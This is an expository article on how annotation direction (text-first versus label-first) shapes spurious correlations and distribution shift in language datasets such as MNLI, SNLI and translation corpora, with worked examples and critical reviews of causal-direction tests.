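# Annotation direction, spurious correlations and the robustness of language models to distribution shift

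## What distribution shift is and why the order of text and label matters

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It is a common reason why text classifiers, which sort texts into categories, do well in tests but badly in use. The harm depends partly on how people made the training data. They may label existing texts, or start with a label and write a text to fit it. This order, called the annotation direction, affects which accidental patterns predict the label and which later changes in the data will make the model fail.

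MNLI, a dataset of 433,000 sentence pairs, is a well-known case in which the label came before the text. It was built for natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Williams, Nangia and Bowman describe how they built it in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017). They took premises from sources such as travel guides and telephone transcripts and asked crowdworkers to write three hypotheses for each: one that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. An easy way to write a false sentence is to negate a true one. For the premise "Met my first girlfriend that way", for example, a worker wrote "I didn't meet my first girlfriend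 until later". Habits like this made the label partly predictable from the hypothesis alone. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports that a classifier that never saw the premise scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for always guessing the most common label.

A model can therefore do well on MNLI by treating "not" as a sign of contradiction, without working out what either sentence means. Few training examples go against this shortcut. In the split that *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) used, only 1,521 of 206,175 training examples combine entailment with a negation word. Suppose a company uses the model to check summaries against documents. The document reads "The clinic stayed shut throughout August" and the summary reads "The clinic did not open in August". The correct label is entailment,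 but a model using the shortcut would predict contradiction. The people who wrote the summaries weren't asked to write contradictions, so negation in their sentences no longer predicts the label.

Ordinary training does not protect against distribution shift, where the joint distribution P(X, Y) of text X and label Y in use differs from the one in training. It picks the model with the lowest average error on the pooled training data (empirical risk minimisation). The usual guarantees for this procedure assume that future examples are independent draws from the same distribution, so they no longer hold when the distribution shifts. Schölkopf (2019), in *Causality for Machine Learning*, gives the example of a vision system that fails to recognise a cow because the cow is standing on a beach.

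### What makes a feature spurious

A spurious feature is a property of the text that predicts the label in the training data but that, in the analyst's judgement, should not affect the prediction. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) leave this judgement to the analyst in each application. An analyst may, for example, let a model use film genre to predict a review's rating in one application but not in another.

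Statistics alone probably can't identify the dangerous correlations, because doing so takes knowledge of the subject. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing" in data where both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. A reviewer might easily dislike pizza but would hardly use "amazing" as an insult. Swapping "pizza" for "movie" usually preserves the sentiment, while swapping "amazing" for "greasy" reverses it. A table of correlations doesn't show this difference. Using a toy grammar, Eisenstein finds that individual words carry no information about the label only when several probabilities balance exactly, so nearly every word in real data will correlate with some label.

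Negation is an awkward case because it affects meaning. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes a feature's probability of necessity from its probability of sufficiency. The first is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature. The second is the chance that adding the feature to a text that lacks it, and that has a different label, would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. "Not" often scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. Without the "not" in "The differential will not grow", a reader can no longer tell whether the sentence contradicts its premise. A good inference model therefore has to take the word into account. Negation counts as spurious in MNLI in the sense that a model should not rely on the word's presence regardless of the premise.

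### Causal and anticausal tasks

A causal graph is a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) defines X as having a causal effect on Y if forcing X to one value instead of another changes the distribution of Y. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses an espresso machine to show how this differs from correlation. The pressure in the boiler and the reading on the gauge can each be used to predict the other. But the arrow runs only from pressure to reading, because breaking the gauge so that it shows zero doesn't change the pressure.

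The same reasoning applies to labels. When a reader labels an existing text, the arrow runs from text to label. Changing the words before the reader sees them might change the label, but changing the recorded label afterwards does not change the text. The arrow runs the other way when a writer composes a text to match a given label. MNLI only partly fits this second case because the premise existed before anyone chose a label. Its graph has two arrows into the hypothesis, one from the premise and one from the label.

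A classifier always goes from text to label, whichever way the arrow points. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, named the two situations:

- In a causal task the label was a response to the text, so the model predicts an effect from its cause (X → Y).
- In an anticausal task the text was a response to the label, so the model predicts a cause from its effect (Y → X).

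Their example of an anticausal task is reading handwritten digits. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention causes the image from which a classifier must infer the digit. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) applied the distinction to language. Intent classification, or working out what a user wants from a message, can be either kind. If the people who wrote the messages stated their intent before writing, the task is anticausal. If other people read the messages later and labeled the intent, the task is causal, even though the messages and labels could look identical in the two datasets.

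### The principle of independent causal mechanisms

The causal direction between text and label matters because of an assumption called the principle of independent causal mechanisms. The assumption is that the process that produces a cause is separate from the process that turns the cause into an effect. One can change without the other changing, and knowing one gives no information about the other.

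In symbols, with C for the cause and E for the effect, probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

P(C, E) = P(C) × P(E | C)

P(C, E) = P(E) × P(C | E)

Both lines are correct as arithmetic. According to the principle, only the factors in the top line correspond to separate processes, so P(C) and P(E | C) can change separately. The factors in the bottom line mix the two processes, so P(E) and P(C | E) generally change together. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The countries have different mixes of altitudes, P(altitude), but the physics that makes high places cold, P(temperature | altitude), is much the same in both. Someone who learned P(altitude | temperature) in Austria would have to learn it again in Switzerland.

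An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a text classifier. Suppose that half of all sentence pairs are contradictions, and that writers put a negation word into 50% of contradictions and 10% of other pairs. Then 30% of pairs have a negation word, and 83% of those are contradictions (25 in every 30). If contradictions then fall to a tenth of all pairs while the writers keep their habits, 14% of pairs have a negation word, and only 36% of those are contradictions (5 in every 14). Only P(label), the distribution of the cause, changed, while P(negation | label) stayed fixed. But the classifier had learned P(label | negation), which fell from 83% to 36% for contradictions.

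The principle says that the process that produces the cause is independent of the process that turns it into the effect. The cause and effect themselves can still be correlated, as altitude and temperature are. Jin and colleagues give the example of one person who asks a question and another who answers it, where either could be replaced without affecting how the other behaves. They add that this can fail, for instance in a classroom, where the person asking knows who will answer and adjusts the question. A mechanism can also change under the principle. In MNLI the mechanism is the way crowdworkers turn a premise and a label into a sentence, and different workers with different instructions would have produced different sentences. The principle implies only that a change in how often each label occurs is no reason, by itself, to expect a change in how people write for a given label.

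### The argument of the 2012 paper

Schölkopf traces the general idea to economics, where Haavelmo stated in 1944 that changing one equation of a causal system leaves the others unchanged. In 2012, Schölkopf and colleagues worked out its consequences for prediction. Schölkopf later recalled that they were prompted by an urban legend about a neural network that seemed to recognise tanks but was really detecting the weather or the time of day in the photographs. They hoped that a classifier that predicted from causes would be less likely to rely on such accidental cues, but then noticed that many classifiers predict causes from effects.

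In a causal task, P(X) is the distribution of the cause, so a change in the mix of texts gives no reason to think that P(Y | X) has changed. This is called covariate shift. It should be the easy case, but the paper cautions that a model fitted to limited data may have learned a simple rule that works on the kinds of text that were plentiful in training and fails on the new ones.

In an anticausal task the stable quantity is P(X | Y), the way texts follow from labels. If only the label frequencies change, to P′(Y), the correct new predictions follow from Bayes' rule:

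P′(Y | X) = P(X | Y) × P′(Y) / P′(X)

where P′(X) is the sum of P(X | y) × P′(y) over all labels y. If the way of writing changes as well, this correction is no longer enough, and the analyst needs further assumptions.

Schölkopf and colleagues also predicted when semi-supervised learning would help. Semi-supervised learning adds unlabelled examples to the training data in the hope that a better estimate of P(X) will improve the estimate of P(Y | X). In a causal task, P(X) should hold no information about P(Y | X), so the extra examples should be useless, but in an anticausal task they may help. Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against three published comparisons, after sorting the datasets by causal direction themselves. In the regression comparison, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156, the lowest value possible in a two-sided test of this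 kind with seven datasets) and made little difference on nine causal ones (p = 0.65). In a comparison of classifiers on 26 datasets, unlabelled data brought no significant gain on the three causal datasets and helped on several of the anticausal or confounded ones.

That fits the prediction, but it is modest evidence. The causal groups are tiny, the team called its sorting of the classification datasets subjective, and failing to find an effect in nine datasets does not show that there is none. The team also acknowledged that its 2012 paper proves no theorems. Jin and colleagues have since reported a similar pattern in published results on text.

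Its more serious limitation for work on spurious features is that it assumes no hidden third variable influences both cause and effect. Such influence is called confounding, and it is one of the main sources of spurious features. Veitch and colleagues therefore represented the spurious feature separately in the causal graph. They found that the causal direction still matters, and that a remedy designed for one direction can fail in the other.

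### Two cues and one label

A small artificial task makes these ideas easier to calculate with. There are two labels, +1 and −1, each covering half the data. Every text carries a genuine cue G, which stands for its meaning, and a spurious feature S, which stands for something like the presence of a negation word. Each takes the value +1 or −1, and for either label:

| Quantity | In training | In use |
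|---|---|---|
| Genuine cue agrees with the label, P(G = Y) | 75% | 75% |
| Spurious feature agrees with the label, P(S = Y) | 90% | may be anything |

Among texts with the same label, whether G agrees with the label has no bearing on whether S does.

The numbers come from Colored MNIST, an image task that *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced. The task is to classify handwritten digits as low (0–4) or high (5–9). A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, and each image is coloured red or green. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training set, 80% in another and 10% in the test set, so in training it predicts the label better than the digit does. A model trained in the ordinary way relied mainly on colour, and its accuracy on the test set fell below chance. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduced the images to two bits, one for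 the digit and one for the colour, which is the form used here.

Different processes can produce the training column. In an anticausal version, writers receive a label, convey it correctly 75% of the time, and out of habit add the matching value of S 90% of the time. In a causal version, readers label existing texts by their meaning, but their labels differ from G 25% of the time. They ignore S, which is initially unrelated to the label. Whoever compiles the dataset then keeps 90% of the texts in which S matches the label and 10% of the rest. The resulting association between S and the label is due to selection, meaning that a text's inclusion in the dataset depended on both variables. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) built anticausal, confounded and selected variants of the coloured digits in similar ways.

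Both histories produce every combination of Y, G and S in exactly the same proportions, so no amount of this kind of training data could be enough to tell which one took place. That information has to come from whoever made the dataset, and *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) recommends that people who collect text data record the causal direction as they go.

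## Working out whether the text or the label came first

The most reliable way to establish the annotation direction is to find out how people made the dataset. The paper that introduced it usually explains this, and the annotators' instructions may too. Jin and colleagues sort tasks mainly by timing. The item that existed first is normally the cause, provided that someone produced the other item from it. Their method comes down to three questions:

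- Which existed first, the input that the model reads or the output that it must predict?
- Did someone produce the later item from the earlier one?
- Did something else produce both?

When someone produced the later item from the earlier one, the task is causal if the input came first and anticausal if the output did. But one thing can precede another without causing it, so the analyst also has to ask whether changing one would have changed the other. Suppose a shop wants to predict from customers' complaints which products they will return. The complaint comes before the return, but a broken hinge may have caused both, and rewording the complaint would not have fixed the hinge. In that case the task is confounded, and is neither causal nor anticausal. When people produce both items together, the analyst can't use timing and has to rely on that question alone.

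### Common tasks

The table follows the classification by Jin and colleagues.

| Task | What existed first | What people produced from it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Article | Summary | Causal |
| Parsing | Sentence | A linguist's analysis of its grammar | Causal |
| Identifying a trait of the author | The trait | Text | Anticausal |
| Answering questions from Natural Questions | Question | Answer | Causal |
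| Answering questions from SQuAD | Answer | Question | Anticausal |
| Intent labelled by other people | Message | Intent label | Causal |
| Intent stated by the author before writing | Intent | Message | Anticausal |
| English-to-Spanish translation, English original | English text | Spanish text | Causal |
| English-to-Spanish translation, Spanish original | Spanish text | English text | Anticausal |

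Two datasets for the same task can have opposite causal directions. Natural Questions starts from questions such as search queries, which annotators then answered. For SQuAD, annotators received a piece of text and wrote questions about it. Question answering is therefore a causal task on Natural Questions and an anticausal one on SQuAD. If the task is to write questions instead, both directions are reversed. Jin and colleagues note that people often combine such datasets without regard to direction.

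The SQuAD entry is debatable. The passage came before the question, but an annotator might have thought of a question before choosing the exact words that answer it. A graph with only two variables, text and label, omits part of this process, as it does for MNLI, where the premise existed before anyone chose a label.

Translation datasets usually mix both directions, and they also provide the clearest cases in which both items come from a third source. *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) points out that both sides of a sentence pair are sometimes translations from a third language. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of discrepancies between language versions of operator manuals for farm machinery, used English as the reference without knowing which language each manual was first written in. It gives a speculative example of a longer history, in which one Dutch original leads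 to a German version, to a Danish one by way of Norwegian and Swedish, and to a Finnish one by way of English. The documentation might help identify the original, since the EU's Machinery Directive distinguishes "Original instructions" from a "Translation of the original instructions".

### Sentiment: whose rating is it?

Jin and colleagues class review sentiment as anticausal because a customer's opinion leads to the review. That fits a customer who clicks on one star and then explains why. But another customer may list the good and bad points first and then decide on a rating. In some datasets, the labels come from annotators who only read the review. Lyu and Jin (2023) treat these as three different psychological processes in *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*. The rating causes the review in the first process, while the review causes the customer's rating in the second and the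 annotator's in the third.

Readers and writers often disagree about what a text expresses. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled each of their own posts as neutral or with the emotions it expressed, from a list of 27. Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. Their agreement with the writers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0 to 0.45. Language models agreed with the writers somewhat more than human readers did, and readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer agreed more than other readers. So a model trained on readers' labels learns to predict something different from one trained on writers' labels.

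Even the labels that writers gave their own posts in this study have an uncertain direction. The emotion came before the post, but the writer recorded the label afterwards, possibly a year later. If writers labelled from memory of how they had felt, the task is anticausal. If they judged by rereading their own words, they were labelling existing texts much as a stranger would, and the task is closer to causal.

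Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to infer from reviews alone whether customers had written the text or chosen the rating first, since they could not ask the customers whose reviews make up established datasets. They used the peak-end rule from psychology, which holds that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. They assumed that customers who choose a rating first rely on this kind of quick impression, while customers who write first weigh everything they have written.

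A classifier gave each sentence a sentiment score s between 1 and 5. For a review of n sentences, the two processes predict different star ratings:

Review first: (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n

Rating first: (s_peak + sₙ) / 2

where s_peak is the score furthest from the neutral value of 3. Lyu and colleagues assigned each review to whichever prediction was closer to the actual rating. One four-star review of a bar had sentence scores of 4.57, 4.67, 4.53, 4.20 and 1.60. The first formula predicts about 3.9 stars and the second about 3.1, so they classed it as review first. By this method customers wrote the review first in 56% of cases on Yelp, 54% on Amazon and 39% in a set of app reviews.

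Those shares are weak evidence of whether customers wrote the review or chose the rating first. Every review must fall into one of two classes, so a formula unrelated to that order could also produce a split near half. The link between quick impressions and choosing the rating first is also an assumption.

Lyu and colleagues cite a further experiment in support. They gave six language models prompts that described whether the reviewer had chosen the rating or written the review first. On rating-first reviews, five models did better with the correct description than with the wrong one, and the sixth did equally well with both. On review-first reviews, three models did better with the correct description and three did worse. GPT-4 was among those that did worse, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy out of 100) of 54.2 with the correct description and 58.6 with the wrong one.

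Someone with a sentiment dataset should therefore ask who supplied the labels and when. If later readers labelled the text, the task is causal. If the labels are customers' own star ratings, the dataset probably mixes both directions. The order in which the website's form asked for the stars and the text may be better evidence of the direction than the peak-end rule.

### Comparing description lengths

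When nobody recorded the order, an analyst can look for traces of it in the data. The two-cue example showed that different histories can leave identical data, so any check of this kind needs an extra assumption. Jin and colleagues use the principle of independent causal mechanisms. If the cause and the mechanism share no information, describing them separately wastes nothing. Describing the effect first, and then how to get back from effect to cause, may repeat some information and so take longer. In symbols, up to a constant:

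K(P(C)) + K(P(E | C)) ≤ K(P(E)) + K(P(C | E))

K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. No procedure can compute it in general, so Jin and colleagues instead used minimum description length, the number of bits needed to compress the data.

Their method for the conditional terms can be pictured as one person sending Spanish sentences to another who already has the English versions. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the sentences without a model, using log₂V bits per token (a word or piece of a word), where V is the size of the vocabulary. Both people then train the same translation model on those pairs. The sender uses the model's predictions to encode the next 0.2%, and text that the model gives probability p takes −log₂p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue through ten blocks, the last of which holds half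 the data. The faster the model learns to predict the text, the fewer bits the sender needs in total. For the unconditional terms, a language model replaces the translation model.

Jin and colleagues tested translation because the original and the translation are both text, whereas a classification label is much simpler than its text. They built six datasets from European Parliament speeches and the news site Global Voices, using pairs in which the original side was known. They treated a speech as the original when it was in the speaker's language. The totals below are in kilobits (thousands of bits).

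| Original and translation | Original encoded first | Translation encoded first |
|---|---|---|
| English, translated into Spanish | 2,080 | 2,427 |
| Spanish, translated into English | 3,403 | 3,590 |
| English, translated into French | 524 | 590 |
| French, translated into English | 759 | 703 |
| Spanish, translated into French | 759 | 811 |
| French, translated into Spanish | 721 | 761 |

The description was shorter with the original text first in five of the six cases. For English texts translated into Spanish, describing the English took 46.5 kilobits and describing the Spanish given the English took 2,034.0, for a total of 2,080.5. Describing the Spanish first took 106.0 kilobits and the English given the Spanish took 2,320.9, for a total of 2,426.9. Putting the original first was therefore 346 kilobits shorter, or about 14%.

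The exception is French texts translated into English. Jin and colleagues suggest that the dataset may be too small, at 16,000 pairs, or that shared grammar and meaning confound the two texts. But starting with English gave the shorter total whichever language was the original, so the test did not detect the direction for this language pair. It was right about the texts translated from English only because it gave the same answer for both datasets. For English-Spanish and Spanish-French, the order that gave the shorter total did change with the original.

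Jin and colleagues gave no significance test and said that constructing one was, as far as they knew, an open problem. As a rough guide, guessing by fair coin flip would get at least five out of six right 11% of the time.

The numbers are also implausible. The English side of the largest set took 46.5 kilobits for about 81,000 sentences, or less than one bit per sentence, far too little for a real encoding of text. The Spanish side took 106 kilobits alone but 2,034 when the English was already known, although extra information should not make a text harder to compress. The results for the language models and the translation models were probably reported on different scales. The result is still five to one when the comparison uses only the translation models' figures, so the pattern may well be real. But the totals are not true description lengths, and the test is too unreliable to determine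 the direction of a single dataset.

### Whether unlabelled data helps

To test the 2012 prediction that unlabelled inputs help in anticausal tasks but not in causal ones, Jin and colleagues made an artificial language pair by encoding English sentences with ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet. Applying the cipher twice restores the original, so at this stage neither side is more natural as a cause. They then corrupted one side by masking words, shuffling part of the sequence, moving the end to the beginning and inserting random characters, with every noise probability set at 5%. The corrupted side counts as the effect because it depends on the clean side plus noise.

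They trained a model in each direction on each dataset, with and without extra unlabelled text. The scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely the output matches a reference text on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Cause and effect | Task | Score without unlabelled text | Gain from unlabelled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to cipher | Causal | 19.20 | 1.84 |
| English to cipher | Anticausal | 7.75 | 38.02 |
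| Cipher to English | Causal | 17.08 | 4.05 |
| Cipher to English | Anticausal | 7.97 | 38.01 |

The gap is very large and appears in both datasets, but the design probably exaggerates it. The extra training taught the model to restore corrupted text, and the anticausal task consists largely of doing the same. The causal task requires the model to reproduce random corruption, which no amount of extra training could teach it to predict. The experiment shows that the predicted effect can occur in sequences of text, but it is a poor guide to the effect's size in ordinary datasets.

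A survey of published results by Jin and colleagues found a much smaller difference. Unlabelled data improved scores by an average of 0.04 points in 55 causal cases (standard deviation 4.23) and 1.70 points in 50 anticausal cases (standard deviation 2.05), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.011). Their smaller survey of domain adaptation (adjusting a model to a new kind of text) also matched the prediction.

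Both surveys depend on what researchers chose to study and publish. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that selection bias and uneven effort across tasks may have amplified the gaps. The gaps may also reflect the kind of task. Parsing, tagging and summarisation, which are causal in their scheme, require a structured or written output, whereas review sentiment, which is anticausal, requires only a category. Unlabelled data might help more with categories for reasons unrelated to causal direction. The averages would also change if review sentiment were reclassified as causal, which the work on star ratings makes arguable for at least some datasets.

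Jin and colleagues suggest that an analyst could infer the annotation direction of an undocumented dataset from whether unlabelled data helps. With spreads this wide, this inference would often fail, because a gain of one or two points would be unremarkable in either group.

### What the original language changes in translation

Ni, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Original or Translated?*, built a larger set of European Parliament translations to study translation direction in more detail. It covers five language pairs, with 92,000 to 248,000 training examples in each direction. Translated text used a smaller vocabulary than original text in the same language and was wordier, both features of what linguists call translationese. English text had 1.13 words per German word when it was translated from German, but 1.04 when it was the original.

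These differences affect how well a translation system scores. Ni and colleagues trained German-to-English systems on the same amount of data but varied how much of it was originally German. Systems scored higher when more of their training data had been translated in the same direction as the test sentences. As the originally German share rose from none to all, the BLEU score rose from 24.7 to 31.3 on test sentences that were originally German and fell from 35.9 to 27.1 on those that were originally English.

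Graham and Haddow (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, recommended leaving out test sentences whose source side is itself a translation, because these can distort a system's score. Ni and colleagues later found, however, that such sentences do not always raise the score, and that the result depends on the direction of the training data. They recommend reporting results for test data with original sources and with translated sources, and stating the training direction where possible.

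Ni and colleagues also asked whether training in the causal direction is better in itself, judging each system by its average score on both kinds of test data. English originals and German originals may differ in topic and sentence length, so they paired training sentences of similar length and content from the two sources. Causal training scored higher in six of ten translation tasks and lower in four. The effect ranged from +12.25 BLEU for Spanish-to-English to −3.58 for German-to-French. The largest figure comes from an anticausal system that did unusually badly on both tests, and without it the top of the range is +5.84. The researchers could not explain why the sign varied, and thought that uncontrolled variables might be involved. Knowing the direction therefore helps in choosing matching test data, but it is not enough to predict which training data will give the better system overall.

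Their results with unlabelled text don't fit the simple prediction either. In self-training, a system translates extra source-language text and then learns from its own output. This raised scores across four tasks by 1.9 to 2.6 BLEU on causal test sentences and by 1.3 to 2.2 on anticausal ones. If unlabelled inputs helped only in the anticausal direction, the anticausal gains should have been larger. This isn't a clean test of the principle, because the labelled training data was half causal and half anticausal and the extra text was all original. But it suggests that matching the extra data to the test data can matter more than the causal direction.

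### Guessing the direction from the texts

People can sometimes tell from the content which text is the original. Researchers labelled English-Chinese pairs by hand for another paper with the same main title, *Original or Translated?* (2022), about estimating translation quality. A sentence about the area of Yellowstone National Park, for example, was probably first written in English. The researchers marked pairs without such clues as having no direction.

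Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich automated the guess about which text is the original in *Machine Translation Models are Zero-Shot Detectors of Translation Direction* (2024). Their method resembles the description-length comparison without its unconditional terms. A translation model calculates the probability of each text given the other, averaged per token so that length matters less. They classify the text that is easier to predict from the other as the translation. They reason that translators tend to simplify and standardise, which makes their output more predictable.

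With the model that did best on human translations, this method identified the translation direction for 66% of sentences and 80% of documents with at least ten sentences. It did better on the output of modern translation systems, with 75% of sentences and 96% of documents correct. That is useful because, according to *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026), the training data of leading language models probably already contains a large share of machine-translated text. On the output of older translation systems, which is often ungrammatical, it was right for 42% of sentences, which is worse than guessing.

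Wastl and colleagues also applied the method to a plagiarism dispute. Critics had accused the author of a German doctoral thesis of copying from an English book, but nobody could find the book in any library, and it may be a forgery made to discredit the thesis. Across 86 matching passages, the model favoured German as the original. To check whether this could be chance, the researchers randomly swapped the two probabilities within passages 10,000 times and counted how often the difference was at least as large (p = 0.0002). The description-length study lacked a significance test of this kind. The test does not rule out that the model favours one language regardless of which text came first, and such a bias can be strong. For human translations between German and French, the same model identified the direction correctly for 90% of sentences with a German original but only 51% of those with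 a French one. Wastl and colleagues advise looking for other evidence before reaching a conclusion in the plagiarism case.

Newer compression-based tests mostly deal with data other than prose. *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression* (Tran, Duong and colleagues, 2025) uses neural networks to estimate description lengths for pairs of variables, and reports better overall results than related methods. *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models* (Prasad, Obeid Guzman and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the text experiments, because it uses a language model to score two event sequences, such as alarms from two parts of a telephone network, in both orders. The method averages over 1,111 random relabellings to keep the symbols' meanings from affecting the scores, and repeats each sequence once so that the model can pick up its pattern.

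On artificial pairs, in which one program generated a sequence and another transformed it, the method found the right direction 92% of the time, falling to 79% for the shortest sequences, of 16 to 41 symbols. Language models asked directly which sequence was the cause performed close to chance. The method's success supports the idea behind the description-length comparison, but the artificial pairs had a clean one-way mechanism and no confounding, which is rarely true of real texts and labels.

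These automatic methods all choose between two directions, so they cannot detect when both items came from a third source. Wastl and colleagues tested their method on sentences that people had translated from English into both languages of a pair, so neither answer was right. For Chinese and French, the model classified Chinese as the original 92% of the time.

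## Finding where the spurious correlation came from

Knowing the annotation direction narrows down how a spurious feature became tied to the label, but it usually leaves more than one explanation open. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, build on the work of Veitch and colleagues and distinguish three:

- Writing to fit the label. The label prompts a habit in the writer, and the habit leaves the feature in the text. The arrows run from label to habit to feature.
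- Confounding. A hidden variable influences both the label and the feature. Arrows run from it to each of them, and there is no arrow between the two.
- Selection. The label and the feature both affect whether an example enters the dataset. Arrows run from each of them into that decision. They can be unrelated in the full pool of texts and still be correlated among the texts that someone kept.

MNLI is an example of writing to fit the label, since a worker who needs a false sentence adds "not". As an example of confounding, Veitch and colleagues describe a model that uses the text of a product review to predict how many readers voted it helpful. People who review books may be more positive than people who review clothing, and book buyers may also be more likely to click "helpful". The type of product would then affect both the tone of the review and the number of votes, and a model could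 learn to treat a positive tone as a sign of a helpful review.

Selection is easy to produce on purpose. For one experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers kept only the positive restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance and the negative ones that didn't. A model trained on these reviews learned to predict positive sentiment whenever a review mentioned ambiance. Selection can also happen by accident. Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, horror will look like a better genre than it is.

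A feature can also influence the label through the text itself. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. In that case, part of the correlation between tone and votes is not spurious.

### Three ways to reach 90% agreement

If writers write text to fit a given label and add the matching value of the spurious feature S 90% of the time, they directly produce the 90% agreement in the two-cue example.

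As an example of selection, suppose someone starts with 1,800 texts in which S is unrelated to the label, so it matches the label in 900 of them. They keep every matching text and one in nine of the others. That leaves 900 matching texts and 100 others, so S matches the label in 90% of the remaining texts.

For confounding, let a hidden variable U take the values +1 and −1 equally often. It agrees with the label with probability a and, independently, with S with the same probability. The label and S agree with each other when U agrees with both or with neither:

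a² + (1 − a)² = 0.9

The solution above one half is a = (1 + √0.8) / 2, or about 94.7%. If writers then convey the label correctly 75% of the time whatever the value of U, the data match the training column of the earlier table exactly. The two links don't have to be equally strong, but neither can fall below 90%, even if the other is perfect. So a weak common cause can't explain a strong correlation by itself.

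Since the proportions are the same, the analyst needs information from outside the finished dataset. If selection is the source and the original pool still exists, S and the label will agree in only 50% of its texts. If confounding is the source and someone recorded the hidden variable, the analyst can split the data by it. Among texts with U = +1, 94.7% have the label +1 whether or not S is +1, so S no longer helps predict the label. (S and the label still agree in 90% of these texts because nearly all of them have +1 for both, so counting agreements would be misleading.) If the writers' habits are the source, the correlation should survive both checks, and the analyst can look for its cause in the instructions the writers received.

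Grunenwald and colleagues created all three kinds of correlation in real text. They produced one by inserting a word tied to the label before common words such as "the" and "of", another by letting a random hidden variable influence both the label and an inserted feature, and the third by keeping chosen proportions of matching and non-matching texts. They wanted to compare training methods, but their work also shows that all three kinds can be produced in ordinary prose as well as in a two-bit example.

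### How the instructions shaped inference data

The effect of instructions is easiest to see in SNLI, the Stanford dataset on which MNLI was modeled. About 2,500 crowdworkers helped produce its 570,152 sentence pairs, according to *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). Each worker saw a photo's caption, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions. The instructions included a worked example for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field". The last column below lists some words that Gururangan and colleagues later found to be associated with each label.

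| Caption requested | Example in the instructions | Give-away words |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely true (entailment) | "There are animals outdoors." | animal, instrument, outdoors, some, at least |
| Might be true (neutral) | "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." | tall, sad, first, favorite, because |
| Definitely false (contradiction) | "The pets are sitting on a couch." | nobody, no, never, sleeping, cat |

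Most of these words suggest a way of finishing the task quickly. Replacing "dog" with "animal" or "two" with "some" gives a sentence that must still be true, while adding a reason or an adjective gives one that may or may not be. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" probably appears so often because many of the photos showed dogs. The example seems to have influenced people too, since it contains "animals" and "outdoors" and its neutral caption adds a purpose, "to catch a stick".

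Gururangan and colleagues found the words with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ P(word, label) / (P(word) × P(label)) ]

The value is zero when the two are unrelated and positive when they occur together more often than they would by chance. The researchers added 100 to the counts to keep rare words from dominating the ranking.

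The length of a hypothesis also helped predict its label. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. Many workers seem to have written true captions by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailments, every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs.

A simple classifier given only the hypothesis, as individual words and pairs of adjacent words, labeled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. No single word accounts for this, because even the most predictive words are fairly rare. On MNLI, accuracy fell only from 53.9% to 52.3% when the premises came from new sources, such as letters. The annotators' writing habits still predicted the label because the writing task was the same.

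Artifacts of this kind can occur even when the labels are correct. When Bowman and colleagues had four more people label about a tenth of the pairs, the majority label matched the writer's in 91.2% of them. For example, each contradiction pair can be a good example of contradiction even if the contradictions as a group mention cats too often.

Gururangan and colleagues also split the test sets into easy pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three full inference models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI the scores were 87.6% and 64.1%. The gap suggests that the models relied on the artifacts, although some of it may exist because pairs with a revealing hypothesis are also simpler to reason about.

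The problem is worse in some inference datasets than in others. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study by Poliak and colleagues in which hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. SNLI hasn't changed, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top signs of contradiction for a model that sees only the hypothesis.

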